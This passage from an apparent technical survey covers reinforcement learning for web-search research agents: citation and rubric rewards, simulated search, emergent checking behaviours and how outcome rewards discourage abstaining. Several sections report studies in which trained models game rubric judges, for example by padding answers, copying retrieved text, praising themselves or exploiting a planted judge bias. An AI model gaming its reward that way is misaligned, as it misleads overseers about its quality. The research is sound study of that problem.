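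During reinforcement learning, DR Tulu's citation precision on ScholarQA rose from 65.3 to 90.5, and its citation recall rose from 51.6 to 71.6. It is unclear how much the citation reward contributed to these gains. Shao and colleagues split one run in two at step 650, and by step 1,300 the branch without the reward had a slightly higher average score (61.2 versus 60.6). They left the reward off to save judge calls, but turned it back on near the end of the final run because citations had got worse.

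These checks treat every claim separately. An answer could cite ten true facts and still have no evidence for its conclusion. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, designed a reward that requires the evidence to connect. It applies to multi-hop questions, which a language model first splits into single facts with blanks for the unknown names. A fact counts only if it passes three checks:

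- The final response names everything that belongs in the blanks.
- The pages that the response cites support the completed fact.
- A chain of other supported facts links it to the final answer, unless it contains the answer itself.

The rubric score is the number of facts that pass, divided by the total:

$$R_{\text{rubric}} = \frac{|\text{facts identified, supported and connected}|}{|\text{all facts in the question}|}$$

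The software divides this score by the highest one in the group to get $\hat R_{\text{rubric}}$, and combines it with the outcome reward $R_{\text{outcome}}$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise:

$$R = 0.7\,R_{\text{outcome}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{outcome}}\,\hat R_{\text{rubric}}$$

Answering the question about the singer behind the fragrance Curious takes two facts, who the singer is and where that person was born. The rewards below apply if at least one rollout in the group proves both.

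| Final answer | Facts that the cited pages support | Rubric score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, Mississippi | Both | 1 | 1.00 |
| McComb, Mississippi | Spears was born in McComb | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| McComb, Mississippi | Curious is a Spears fragrance | 0 | 0.70 |
| Houston | Curious is a Spears fragrance | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the response proves a fact about Spears, but nothing it cites connects her to McComb. Without the connection check, it would get the same reward as the second row. When Zhang and colleagues removed this check, the agent learned to get credit for names that fit isolated facts but had nothing to do with the answer. Its score on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of facts that are hard to find on the web, fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

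Giving the rubric score to wrong answers as well lowered the BrowseComp score even more, to 13.3%. Early in training, most answers in a group are wrong, so a well-cited wrong answer can score above the group's average, and training then reinforces it.

With input limited to 64,000 tokens, as in training, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 17.9% on BrowseComp when trained with the new reward and 16.0% when trained with an ordinary outcome reward. With the limit doubled, the scores were 24.8% and 18.9%. The supervised model had scored 20.5% at the doubled limit, so training on outcomes alone had made the agent worse at long searches. These figures compare two rewards on small models in January 2026 and don't show how well the strongest agents do.

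The method needs questions that already contain the facts to check. Zhang and colleagues doubt that it can transfer directly to open questions, because someone who asks about crows, for example, has not listed what a good answer should prove. Even so, the trained agent wrote better reports than one trained with ordinary GRPO, scoring 42.0 on DeepResearchBench compared with 39.3.

### How these judges differ from WebGPT's

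| | WebGPT's reward model | DR Tulu's rubric judge | Zhang and colleagues' judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the criteria | Researchers, as general instructions to contractors | A language model, for each question and again during training | A language model, from the facts in each question |
| What the judge receives | Question, quotes and answer | Question, answer and one criterion | Question, response, facts to check and text from the cited pages |
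| What it produces | One number, comparable only with other answers to the same question | 0, 0.5 or 1 for each criterion | A decision on each fact |

WebGPT's reward model learned the criteria only through the contractors' final choices, so nobody could look up why it scored one answer above another. A rubric judge's score consists of separate decisions that a developer can read and correct. However, people no longer take part in each judgement, and the criteria can contain a language model's mistakes.

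DR Tulu's rubric judge does not receive the sources, so it can catch a factual error only if a criterion states the correct fact or the judge model learned that fact in training. The citation judge reads the cited text, but it checks only whether the text supports the claim, so a false claim can pass if its source makes the same error.

DR Tulu's evolving criteria might reduce one weakness of WebGPT's reward, which did not account for evidence that the model had read but not quoted. GPT-4.1 reads the search results from all eight of DR Tulu's attempts, so it can write a criterion requiring a fact that one attempt found and another omitted. Shao and colleagues still list selective citation among the risks of such systems.

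### How a policy games a rubric

Search agents find loopholes in these rewards. Shao and colleagues report that copying retrieved text word for word can raise citation precision, and they use negative criteria to suppress such copying. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found that even a simple exact-match reward led their agent to write very long answers to increase the chance of including the right one. A strict comparison would score such answers 0, so their check was presumably more lenient. They switched to F1, which penalises extra words.

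The most detailed measurements come from three 2026 studies, none of which trained a search agent. They covered other long-form tasks, mainly medical, scientific and instruction-following questions.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

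| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

Most of the apparent progress late in training under the weak judge was therefore false. Quality also fell on a separate test, HealthBench, where the medical model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward was still rising.

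Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three groups. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer had only implied or left out. In 29%, the answer was about the right topic but did not make the required point. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions.

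They also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

A stronger judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. Even after training with the stronger judge, the trained model was preferred over the original only by strong judges that used the rubric, not by those that judged without it. Its answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Rubrics mostly reward answers for what they include, so adding claims tends to raise the score. WebGPT's comparison data had a similar bias towards length.

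Most of DR Tulu's tests used different judges from GPT-4.1-mini, the judge in training, so its gains are unlikely to come only from that model's quirks. But all four tests use rubrics, as training did, so they could share the same blind spots.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, it is hard to tell when a model starts gaming the judge, because nobody can observe an answer's true quality and a judge has many biases at once. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a known bias. The reward was the normal judge's score, plus 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature: certain words, a blessing, praise for the answer itself, or a particular layout. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on instruction-following and health questions.

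The model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. It did so sooner when the favoured feature was already more common in good answers. On the instruction-following questions, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers, and the model began to exploit them at about step 116. Self-praise was more common in unsuccessful answers, and the model did not begin to exploit it until about step 478.

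Self-praise did the most harm. The model trained on health questions with this bias scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training, even though its reward rose steadily. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy a fixed target. Once it finds a cheap way to satisfy a criterion such as "well organised", every later step reinforces the trick. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore remove a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step and compute the reward from the rest:

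$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the answer satisfies criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the criterion is kept for that step. All answers to the same question are scored on the same kept criteria, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores based on different criteria.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, to check quality every 20 steps. Without dropout, the HealthBench score Claude gave the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. The gap between the two judges grew from 29 to 44 points.

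The next table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| | Health: peak | Health: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the model with half the criteria dropped lost 16.4 points after its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak would have helped far more, as it did for WebGPT, but finding the peak requires a judge that the policy has not learned to exploit.

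Random dropping is less effective when a rubric has redundant criteria. If three criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole, which raised Claude's scores further.

They also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, instead of using dropout, and this led to lower scores than ordinary training. That raises a question about DR Tulu, which also favours such criteria when it decides which ones to keep. A vague criterion that the judge applies inconsistently will produce varied scores too. However, DR Tulu keeps writing new criteria, so its policy has less time to exploit any one of them.

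Another option is to look for loopholes in the rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly write bad answers that satisfied every criterion, then revise the rubric to catch them. On general sets of paired answers, the revised rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. The method has not yet been shown to work for search agents, where loopholes may involve sources as well as wording.

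### Training on the live web

Live search makes training slow and expensive. DR Tulu's final run took 70 days on 16 GPUs. It ran for 4,000 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight answers to each question. That made about a million rollouts, and a typical rollout included three or four tool calls. More GPUs would not have made training faster, because the search services limited how often the software could call them. The project also ran out of search credits several times, and the model kept improving even though every Google search returned an error for a while.

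The web also changes between searches. Shao and colleagues sent 100 queries to Google twice. On average, 7.7 of the top ten results were the same when they repeated a query almost immediately, and 6.0 were the same after a week. Two rollouts with identical queries can therefore receive different evidence, and GRPO will favor the one that happened to get better evidence. DR Tulu's software stores the results of repeated queries to save calls, which should also make rollouts easier to compare.

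Sun and colleagues avoid the web during training by having a second language model play the search engine. They first fine-tune this simulator on real queries and results. It then answers each query with five short invented documents, and one word in its prompt determines whether they are useful or "noisy". The chance of noisy documents grows over the course of training:

$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{\,i/m} - 1}{b - 1}\,(p_e - p_s)$$

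Here $i$ is the current step, $m$ is the total number of steps, $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final chances, and $b$ is normally 4. If the chance rises from 0 to 50%, it is only about 17% halfway through, so the policy can learn how to search before the results become unreliable. This schedule scored 1.2 to 1.9 points higher than a constant 50% chance.

Sun and colleagues then tested the trained agents with real Google searches. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 34.5% exact match on the seven usual question sets after training with a 14-billion-parameter simulator, 33.5% with a 7-billion-parameter one and 30.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Training with Google itself gave 32.8%. The larger simulators' lead over Google is small, at most 1.7 points, while switching from REINFORCE to PPO lowered the score by 1.8 points.

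The simulator's prompt contains the training question and its correct answer, so it can write useful documents about facts it never learned. This works for question sets with known answers, but for an open question about recent events, the simulator would have no reliable information to use. DeepResearcher, another 2025 system, trained with live commercial search instead.

### Keeping notes outside the context

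An agent like Search-R1 keeps everything in one growing text, so on long searches it has to find the important parts again at every step. *Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the model a fresh summary at each step, as WebGPT's browser did, but with much more elaborate notes.

Harness-1 is a 20-billion-parameter agent that finds documents for another model to answer from. The surrounding software, called a harness, stores the full text of every document the agent has retrieved. At each step, it shows the agent a compact summary:

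- documents that might be useful, without duplicates
- up to 30 selected documents, which the agent has labelled by importance
- names and dates that occur in several documents and may connect them
- claims that the agent has asked the software to check against the stored text
- past searches and the remaining space

The agent decides what to search for, which documents to keep, what to check and when to stop.

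The agent receives its reward at the end, based on which relevant documents it found and which it selected. It loses points if it found the answer but did not select the document containing it, or if it took too many steps. A small bonus for using different tools discourages it from repeating the same search command endlessly.

Many early attempts at hard questions ended with no documents selected, so Jiang and colleagues also had to prevent all the rollouts in a group from getting the same reward. Their software automatically selects the top eight results of the first successful search. The agent starts by trying to improve this selection, and different edits lead to different rewards.

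On eight sets of search tasks, Harness-1 selected an average of 73.0% of the relevant documents. Tongyi DeepResearch selected 61.6%, a 32-billion-parameter Search-R1 model 28.9%, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 76%. Harness-1's reinforcement learning used only questions about company filings, yet it also did well on patents and general web searches. It had first learned from GPT-5.4's recorded searches, so its score reflects that imitation and the harness as well as the reward.

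### Commercial research agents

Companies have also used reinforcement learning to build research agents, but outsiders can examine only parts of the work. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI's deep research as an example, alongside Search-R1, and Moonshot AI says it trained Kimi-Researcher with end-to-end reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues list both companies' agents, along with Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, as trained on proprietary data. Alibaba has released Tongyi's weights and evaluation code, but Shao and colleagues reported that it had not released the training code or data, and that the training mainly used questions with short answers.

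It is therefore hard to tell how much of these agents' performance comes from their rewards. GPT-5 with an ordinary search tool averaged 65.8 on DR Tulu's four test sets, slightly more than OpenAI's specialised agent at 64.9. Shao and colleagues take such results as a sign that the underlying model matters a great deal, as well as the research process built around it. The agents differ more clearly in price. On ScholarQA, OpenAI's agent cost about $1.80 per question and Tongyi about 3 cents, while Shao and colleagues estimate that DR Tulu cost about a fifth of a cent.

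## What search behaviour emerges from the training?

Emergent behaviour here means behaviour that was neither demonstrated nor directly rewarded in training. Search-R1 had no demonstrations and its reward depended only on the final answer, so a habit of double-checking facts would be emergent if training produced it. Correct formatting in ReSearch would not count, because ReSearch rewarded it directly.

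One rollout in which a model checks a fact is weak evidence that training taught it to do so, since the model may have done the same before training. A Search-R1 run also produces about 256,000 rollouts, so even rare behaviours are likely to appear in some of them. A better test is to give the model the same questions and prompt before and after training, and count how often the behaviour occurs. The prompt should not ask for the behaviour.

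### Search-R1 learns to search more

Jin and colleagues tracked response length and the number of valid searches while they trained the 7-billion-parameter base model. During the first 100 steps, responses became much shorter and the reward rose slightly. The researchers attribute this to the model dropping filler words and adapting to the task. After that, length and reward both rose considerably, as the model searched more often.

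The later growth does not necessarily mean that the model reasoned at greater length, because the measured length includes retrieved passages.

The rise in searches is good evidence of emergence, because searches were counted throughout training and the reward had no term for searching. However, the count includes only correctly formatted searches, so some of the early rise may come from the model learning to use the tags. The behaviour also depends on the search engine, since a model that received random passages in the follow-up study learned to stop searching.

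### Does the model check its own answers?

Jin and colleagues also report that the model learned to verify its answers, but they support this with individual cases. In the Curious example, for instance, the model searched a third time after it had already found the answer.

The model's reasoning suggests another explanation. Before that search, it wrote that it needed to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi, was, as if the answer were still missing. It mentioned confirming the state only after the search.

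The other example of verification has the same problem. The question is what profession the wrestler Chris Jericho and the singer Gary Barlow have in common. After two searches, the model had described both men as musicians, but it still wrote that it needed to find out whether they shared a profession. It then searched for the shared profession and for Jericho again. It may have been checking, or failed to recognise that it already had the answer.

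In some published cases, however, the model did not verify what it had found. When asked for the title of the rock band Weezer's debut album, it read that the album was called *Weezer* and often referred to as "The Blue Album". It answered "Weezer" without searching again, but the reference answer was "The Blue Album". On a question about a film director, it repeated a query word for word and got the same passage back, so the additional search gave it nothing new to check against.

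A proper test would find the point in each rollout where the model first retrieves the right answer, then compare how often it searches again before and after training. It would also have to measure how often those later searches correct a mistake.

### DeepResearcher trains on the real web

*DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, April 2025) appeared a month after Search-R1 and makes broader claims about emergent behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and live Google searches.

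The model can call two tools, up to ten times in total. The search tool returns ten results, each with a title, a URL and a short extract. The browsing tool passes chosen pages to a separate reading agent, which reads them one segment at a time, saves what is relevant and decides whether to continue. The agent can skip the rest of a page if the first segments are mostly irrelevant. As in Search-R1, the training loss excludes retrieved text.

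Each training step used 256 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of 4,096 rollouts. Zheng and colleagues set up a cluster of 50 servers to handle the resulting burst of requests. Some websites blocked the software or returned irrelevant text, and search services limited the number of requests per second, so the software retried failed calls. It also reused the results of identical queries for about seven days.

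The 80,000 training questions came from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, and three quarters of them were multi-hop. The researchers removed questions that were subjective or potentially harmful, or whose answers were likely to change. They also had the untrained model answer each question ten times without searching, and discarded the question if any attempt contained the right answer. This made it harder for the model to earn rewards from memory and gave it more reason to search.

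The reward is the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference, with a penalty for bad formatting:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is incorrect}\\ F_1(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}}) & \text{if the format is correct}\end{cases}$$

The researchers tested the model on up to 512 questions from each set. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. Search-R1 searched a local copy of Wikipedia, while R1-Searcher used a web search limited to Wikipedia.

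| Question set | Search-R1, base model | R1-Searcher | DeepResearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Natural Questions* | 60.0 | 52.3 | 61.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.2 | 79.1 | 85.0 |
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 53.1 | 64.3 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 47.9 | 65.8 | 66.6 |
| MuSiQue | 27.5 | 25.6 | 29.3 |
| Bamboogle | 57.6 | 65.6 | 72.8 |
| PopQA | 47.0 | 43.4 | 52.7 |

DeepResearcher scored highest on all seven sets by this measure, although Search-R1 had a higher F1 score on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on the real web is a fundamental requirement for strong research skills, but their comparison cannot establish this because the systems also differed in their training questions, rewards and tools. For example, DeepResearcher, unlike Search-R1, was trained on TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. Sun and colleagues later found that training with a good simulated search engine worked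 about as well as training with Google.

### Four behaviours, with one example each

Zheng and colleagues report that four behaviours emerged from training. They illustrate each behaviour with one rollout but do not count how often it occurred before or after training.

| Behaviour | What the model did in the example | Did the prompt or reward encourage it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Listed the steps for a multi-hop question and later merged some of them | Yes. The prompt tells the model to think first about the research plan or what to search next. |
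| Cross-checking | Found the right answer with its first tool call, then continued to look for confirmation | Not by name |
| Reflection | Noticed that the results did not quite match the question and changed its query | Partly. The search tool's description says to use it when the last results were not relevant. |
| Admitting failure | Said that it had not found the answer | No. Such a reply normally earns 0, the same as a completely wrong answer. |

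The evidence for emergence is weakest for planning, because the model was instructed to plan. It is a little stronger for cross-checking, but the example resembles those from Search-R1 and is open to the same doubts. Admitting failure is the most surprising of the four, since the reward does not encourage it. But the model had been trained to follow instructions before Zheng and colleagues started, and it may already have declined to answer some questions. Their training could even have made it decline less often.

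Zheng and colleagues found that the number of tool calls rose during training and was higher for questions that needed more steps. On four-step questions, it was still rising after 34 training steps. Responses also grew longer. They attribute this to more planning and double-checking, but repetition could also explain it.

### Does training create habits or amplify them?

Many researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies habits a model already has, partly because the policy gradient can reinforce only what the model tries. If a model cross-checks an answer in 2% of its rollouts, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 28% chance of including at least one example, and a group of five has about a 10% chance.

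This view fits the definition of emergence above. A habit that grows from 2% to 60% without being requested has emerged, even though the model already had it before training.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) provides some evidence for the amplification view. It compares a base model with versions trained by reinforcement learning and by supervised fine-tuning. One test measured how unlikely the text of 200 successful rollouts from the reinforcement-learning version was under the base model. The reasoning was more unlikely than the search queries, so training had not mainly taught the model to write unusual queries. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that Search-R1's training did not increase the number of supporting documents its queries found.

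Another test counted query sequences that never appeared in the base model's attempts at the same problem. These made up 97.7% of the fine-tuned model's sequences, but only 83.9% of those from the model trained with reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning makes existing strategies that lead to correct answers more likely, without adding many new ones. However, 83.9% is still high. A fresh set of attempts by the base model would also contain new sequences, so the difference from that baseline would be more informative.

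### Useful behaviours became rarer

In October 2025, Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, carried out the kind of test that DeepResearcher lacked. They first had to decide which behaviours to count. They collected 500 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly and a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, got wrong. Language models then compared the two rollouts for each question, explained why one had succeeded, and merged the explanations into four behaviours:

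- information verification, which means checking results across several sources and citing evidence
- authority evaluation, which means noticing conflicts between sources and preferring the more reliable ones
- adaptive search, which means changing strategy in response to earlier results
- error recovery, which means noticing and correcting earlier mistakes

Every successful rollout came from one model and every failed one from another, so some of these behaviours might be typical of Gemini. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong also counted the behaviours in four models on three sets of web tasks and found that better models showed them more often. But better models also differ in many other ways, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused their success.

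They then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO and a reward for correct answers. A language model measured the share of rollouts with each behaviour before and after training. The last column shows results for a version that also received a bonus of 0.1 for each of the four behaviours that appeared in a rollout.

| Behaviour | Before training | Reward for the answer | Reward for the answer and behaviours |
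|---|---|---|---|
| Information verification | 28.3% | 25.2% | 67.3% |
| Authority evaluation | 18.1% | 9.8% | 50.8% |
| Error recovery | 39.7% | 11.2% | 86.5% |

Rewarding the answer made all three behaviours rarer, even though it raised the model's average score on the web tasks from 7.7 to 13.9. This is evidence against the idea that outcome rewards naturally produce careful research. It also complicates the amplification view, because the model already verified information in more than a quarter of its rollouts, yet training did not amplify the habit. Training amplifies a behaviour only if that behaviour is more common in successful rollouts than in failed ones.

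Error recovery may have fallen because the model made fewer mistakes and so had fewer to correct. The experiment also used a very small model, and larger models may benefit more from checking their sources.

The bonus made the behaviours much more common but did not improve the research. On GAIA, a set of practical questions for AI assistants, the model trained with the bonus scored 7.8. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 16.3 in this comparison and 11.7 in the study's main results. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong conclude that the model with the bonus had learned to imitate the behaviours without using them to solve the problem. The bonus may also have had too much influence on hard questions. If every rollout in a group gives a wrong answer, their rewards differ only because of the bonus, so GRPO reinforces the rollouts that appear most careful.

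### Teaching the behaviours first

The same researchers got better results when they taught the behaviours before reinforcement learning, a method they called behaviour priming. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash attempt each training question ten times and kept the rollouts that showed all four behaviours. They fine-tuned the smaller models on these rollouts, then trained them by reinforcement learning with the ordinary outcome reward.

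For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies on either a random selection of Gemini's rollouts or those with correct answers. Each selection contained about 20,000 steps. The table shows average scores after reinforcement learning on GAIA, WebWalkerQA (which requires moving through websites) and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions.

| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3.2-3B-Instruct |
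|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 | 14.5 |
| Random rollouts | 18.4 | 17.2 |
| Rollouts with correct answers | 20.0 | 17.4 |
| Rollouts with all four behaviours | 22.1 | 19.9 |

(The averages follow from the scores for the three tests. The paper prints two of them differently, as 22.3 for Qwen with all four behaviours and 13.3 for Llama with correct answers.)

The paper's abstract reports Llama's gain of 37.2% over reinforcement learning alone. Qwen gained about 60%. On the seven usual question sets, where Qwen already scored 61.7 without priming, priming raised its score by only 6.2%.

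Correct answers in the demonstrations mattered little. One copy of Qwen was fine-tuned only on rollouts that had all four behaviours but ended in a wrong answer, and another only on ones that ended in a right answer. They scored 9.3 and 11.3 after fine-tuning, but 23.5 and 23.6 after reinforcement learning. The outcome reward apparently made up for the wrong answers.

Jin, Paladugu and Xiong suggest that priming works by encouraging exploration. The primed model took more steps and was more likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts. During reinforcement learning, its choices also kept the variety that GRPO needs to learn, while the unprimed model's choices quickly became uniform.

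However, the benefit may come partly from longer demonstrations. The rollouts with all four behaviours averaged 6.8 steps, compared with 3.9 for those selected for correct answers. A model that copies longer searches will search for longer, even if it doesn't get better at judging sources. Choosing rollouts of equal length with and without the behaviours would help separate the two effects.

These behaviours are not emergent in the primed models, because the fine-tuning demonstrated them. The results suggest that a developer who wants a small search agent to check its sources should teach it to do so.

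### Learning to reflect

A model trained to reflect may still misjudge its search results. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) required their model to state a goal for each search and then write "True" or "False" for whether the results met it. The model learned this format from about 1,000 demonstrations by GPT-4o. During reinforcement learning, GPT-4o-mini checked each judgement, and the model received a reward of 0.1 for each correct one.

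Without the reflection reward, the accuracy of the model's judgements stayed near 50%, about the level of random guessing. With it, accuracy settled at a higher level. A reward for correct answers did not teach the model to tell whether a search had worked. With the reflection reward, exact match rose from 0.414 to 0.476 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 0.411 to 0.480 on Bamboogle, but by only about 0.01 on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In a comparison across all seven question sets, the average gain was only 0.008.

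The reflection reward may have worked better than the bonus for the four behaviours because the judge checked whether each reflection was right, while the bonus required only that a behaviour appear. But Fu and colleagues add up the rewards for all searches, so a model could get more reward by making extra searches that are easy to judge.

The RE-Searcher paper also found that changing a single word in a query often produced very different search results. In a test that altered one word in the first query, RE-Searcher was less likely than Search-R1 to go from a right answer to a wrong one. This is useful evidence for reflection, which should help a model recover from a bad search. But RE-Searcher also had demonstrations and explicit search goals, which Search-R1 lacked, so reflection may not account for the whole difference.

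Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, instead had the model reflect on whole attempts. Their method, MR-Search, works as follows:

1. The model searches and answers as in Search-R1.
2. A prompt asks it to reflect on the attempt and improve its answer.
3. The model searches and answers again, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in view.
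4. Training scores the answer to each attempt by exact match.

No one tells the model whether an attempt was right, so it has to judge from the evidence. To calculate an advantage, Xiao and colleagues compare each attempt with the same attempt in other rollouts for the question. They then add the results of later attempts:

$$\tilde r_n = r_n - \mathrm{mean}(\text{other rollouts' rewards for attempt } n), \qquad A_n = \sum_{m=n}^{N} \tilde r_m$$

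Suppose a model gets its first attempt wrong and the next two right. Of the four other rollouts in the group, one is right on the first attempt and two are right on each later attempt. The relative rewards are −0.25, +0.5 and +0.5, so the advantages are +0.75, +1.0 and +0.5. Training reinforces the failed first attempt because it led to better ones. Removing this credit for later success lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average score from 46.0% to 43.8%.

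Xiao and colleagues' version of Search-R1 scored 42.1% with the same base model. With 3 billion parameters, MR-Search scored 41.4% and Search-R1 34.7%. MR-Search normally gets three attempts, so part of its lead could come from extra searching. To test this, they gave Search-R1 the same prompts to reflect, and separately took the most common of several answers from it. MR-Search still did better. Prompting Search-R1 to reflect helped only slightly, while MR-Search kept improving with more attempts than it had in training.

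The prompt asks the model to reflect, so the reflection itself is not emergent, but training seems to have made it more useful. In some published examples the model corrects a mistake, and in others it keeps a correct answer. Counts of how often a new attempt fixes a wrong answer or spoils a right one would give a better idea of what the model learned.

### A proof for searching trees

All these experiments start with a language model already trained on text about planning, checking and correcting mistakes. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under strict assumptions, an untrained network can learn a complete search procedure when it is rewarded only for success.

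Their agent explores a hidden tree in which every node either has $k$ branches or is a leaf, and one leaf contains the goal. The agent can move down a branch or back up. It sees only its current node and whether that node is a branching point, a wrong leaf or the goal. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

Depth-first search is a reliable strategy that follows one branch to its end, backs up, and tries the next. Yang and colleagues first prove that a small transformer can do this with two attention heads, the parts of the network that look up earlier information. One head detects which branches the agent has already tried and makes it less likely to repeat them. The other detects dead ends and makes the agent back up.

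They then prove that the policy gradient can teach the network this strategy in two stages. The first uses trees with one level of branches. The agent learns to avoid repeating a branch and to return from a wrong end, but not to leave a branching point after trying everything below it. It therefore fails on deeper trees unless it happens to choose the right branch at each earlier level. Its success rate on a tree of depth $l$ is at most on the order of

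$$\frac{1}{k^{\,l-1}}$$

With three branches and four levels, that is about 1 in 27.

In the second stage, the agent trains on two-level trees and learns to back up from an exhausted branching point. Its success rate is then at least $1-\epsilon$ on trees of any depth up to a chosen limit, where $\epsilon$ can be as small as desired. A higher limit requires more training, but not deeper training trees.

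The proof assumes that each branch is equally likely to lead to the goal, that there are enough branches, and that the network represents places, actions and labels as orthogonal vectors. It uses a simplified transformer and exact average gradients instead of estimates from sampled rollouts. In the second stage, it holds most of the network fixed. Simulations with three branches and sampled rollouts broadly agreed with the theory.

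If some branches are more likely than others, trying the most likely first gives the shortest search on average. Yang and colleagues prove that this strategy is optimal when the reward shrinks slightly with each step, and that their transformer can represent it. Their evidence that training finds this strategy comes from simulations.

The result is a counterexample to the strongest form of the amplification view, since the network has no search habits to amplify. But the environment makes search much easier to learn. An attempt ends immediately, without reward, if the agent repeats an action at the same place. In Search-R1, a repeated query uses up only one action, and the model can still answer correctly. The tree also has a short, fixed list of moves, whereas a language model can write an almost unlimited number of queries and gets no signal from the search engine when it reaches a dead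 end.

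## What unwanted behaviour does rewarding correct answers teach?

An outcome reward does not teach a model when to say it can't answer, how much evidence it needs, or which requests to refuse. Researchers have traced several unwanted behaviours to these gaps and have tried to remove them by changing the reward.

### Guessing

Under exact match, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so a guess never does worse than abstaining and sometimes earns 1. In GRPO, an abstention has a negative advantage if any rollout in its group guesses right and zero advantage otherwise, so training steadily discourages abstaining. This happened when Search-R1 guessed right on questions whose documents were missing.

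A penalty $c$ for wrong answers changes the calculation. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

and abstaining earns 0. Answering is the better choice only when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With no penalty, the threshold is zero. With $c = 1$ it is 50%, and with $c = 3$ it is 75%.

Yang, Zeng and Li (2026), in *EchoSpec*, measured the effect of a threshold of zero. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with Search-R1's recipe and a prompt that allowed it to abstain, then asked it questions whose evidence they had deleted from the corpus. The untrained model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 training steps, this fell to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

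However, every model tested, including the untrained one, abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was there. So training removed a general reluctance to answer, which had also kept the model from answering some questions it could have got right.

The released Search-R1 model almost never abstains when used with its own prompt template, which does not mention abstaining. When Yang and colleagues gave it a prompt that allowed abstaining, it abstained on 36.6% of the questions when the evidence had been deleted and on 30.2% of the same questions when the evidence was intact. Its training rollouts probably contained few abstentions to discourage, so much of the model's earlier habit of abstaining may have survived.

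### Paying the model to abstain

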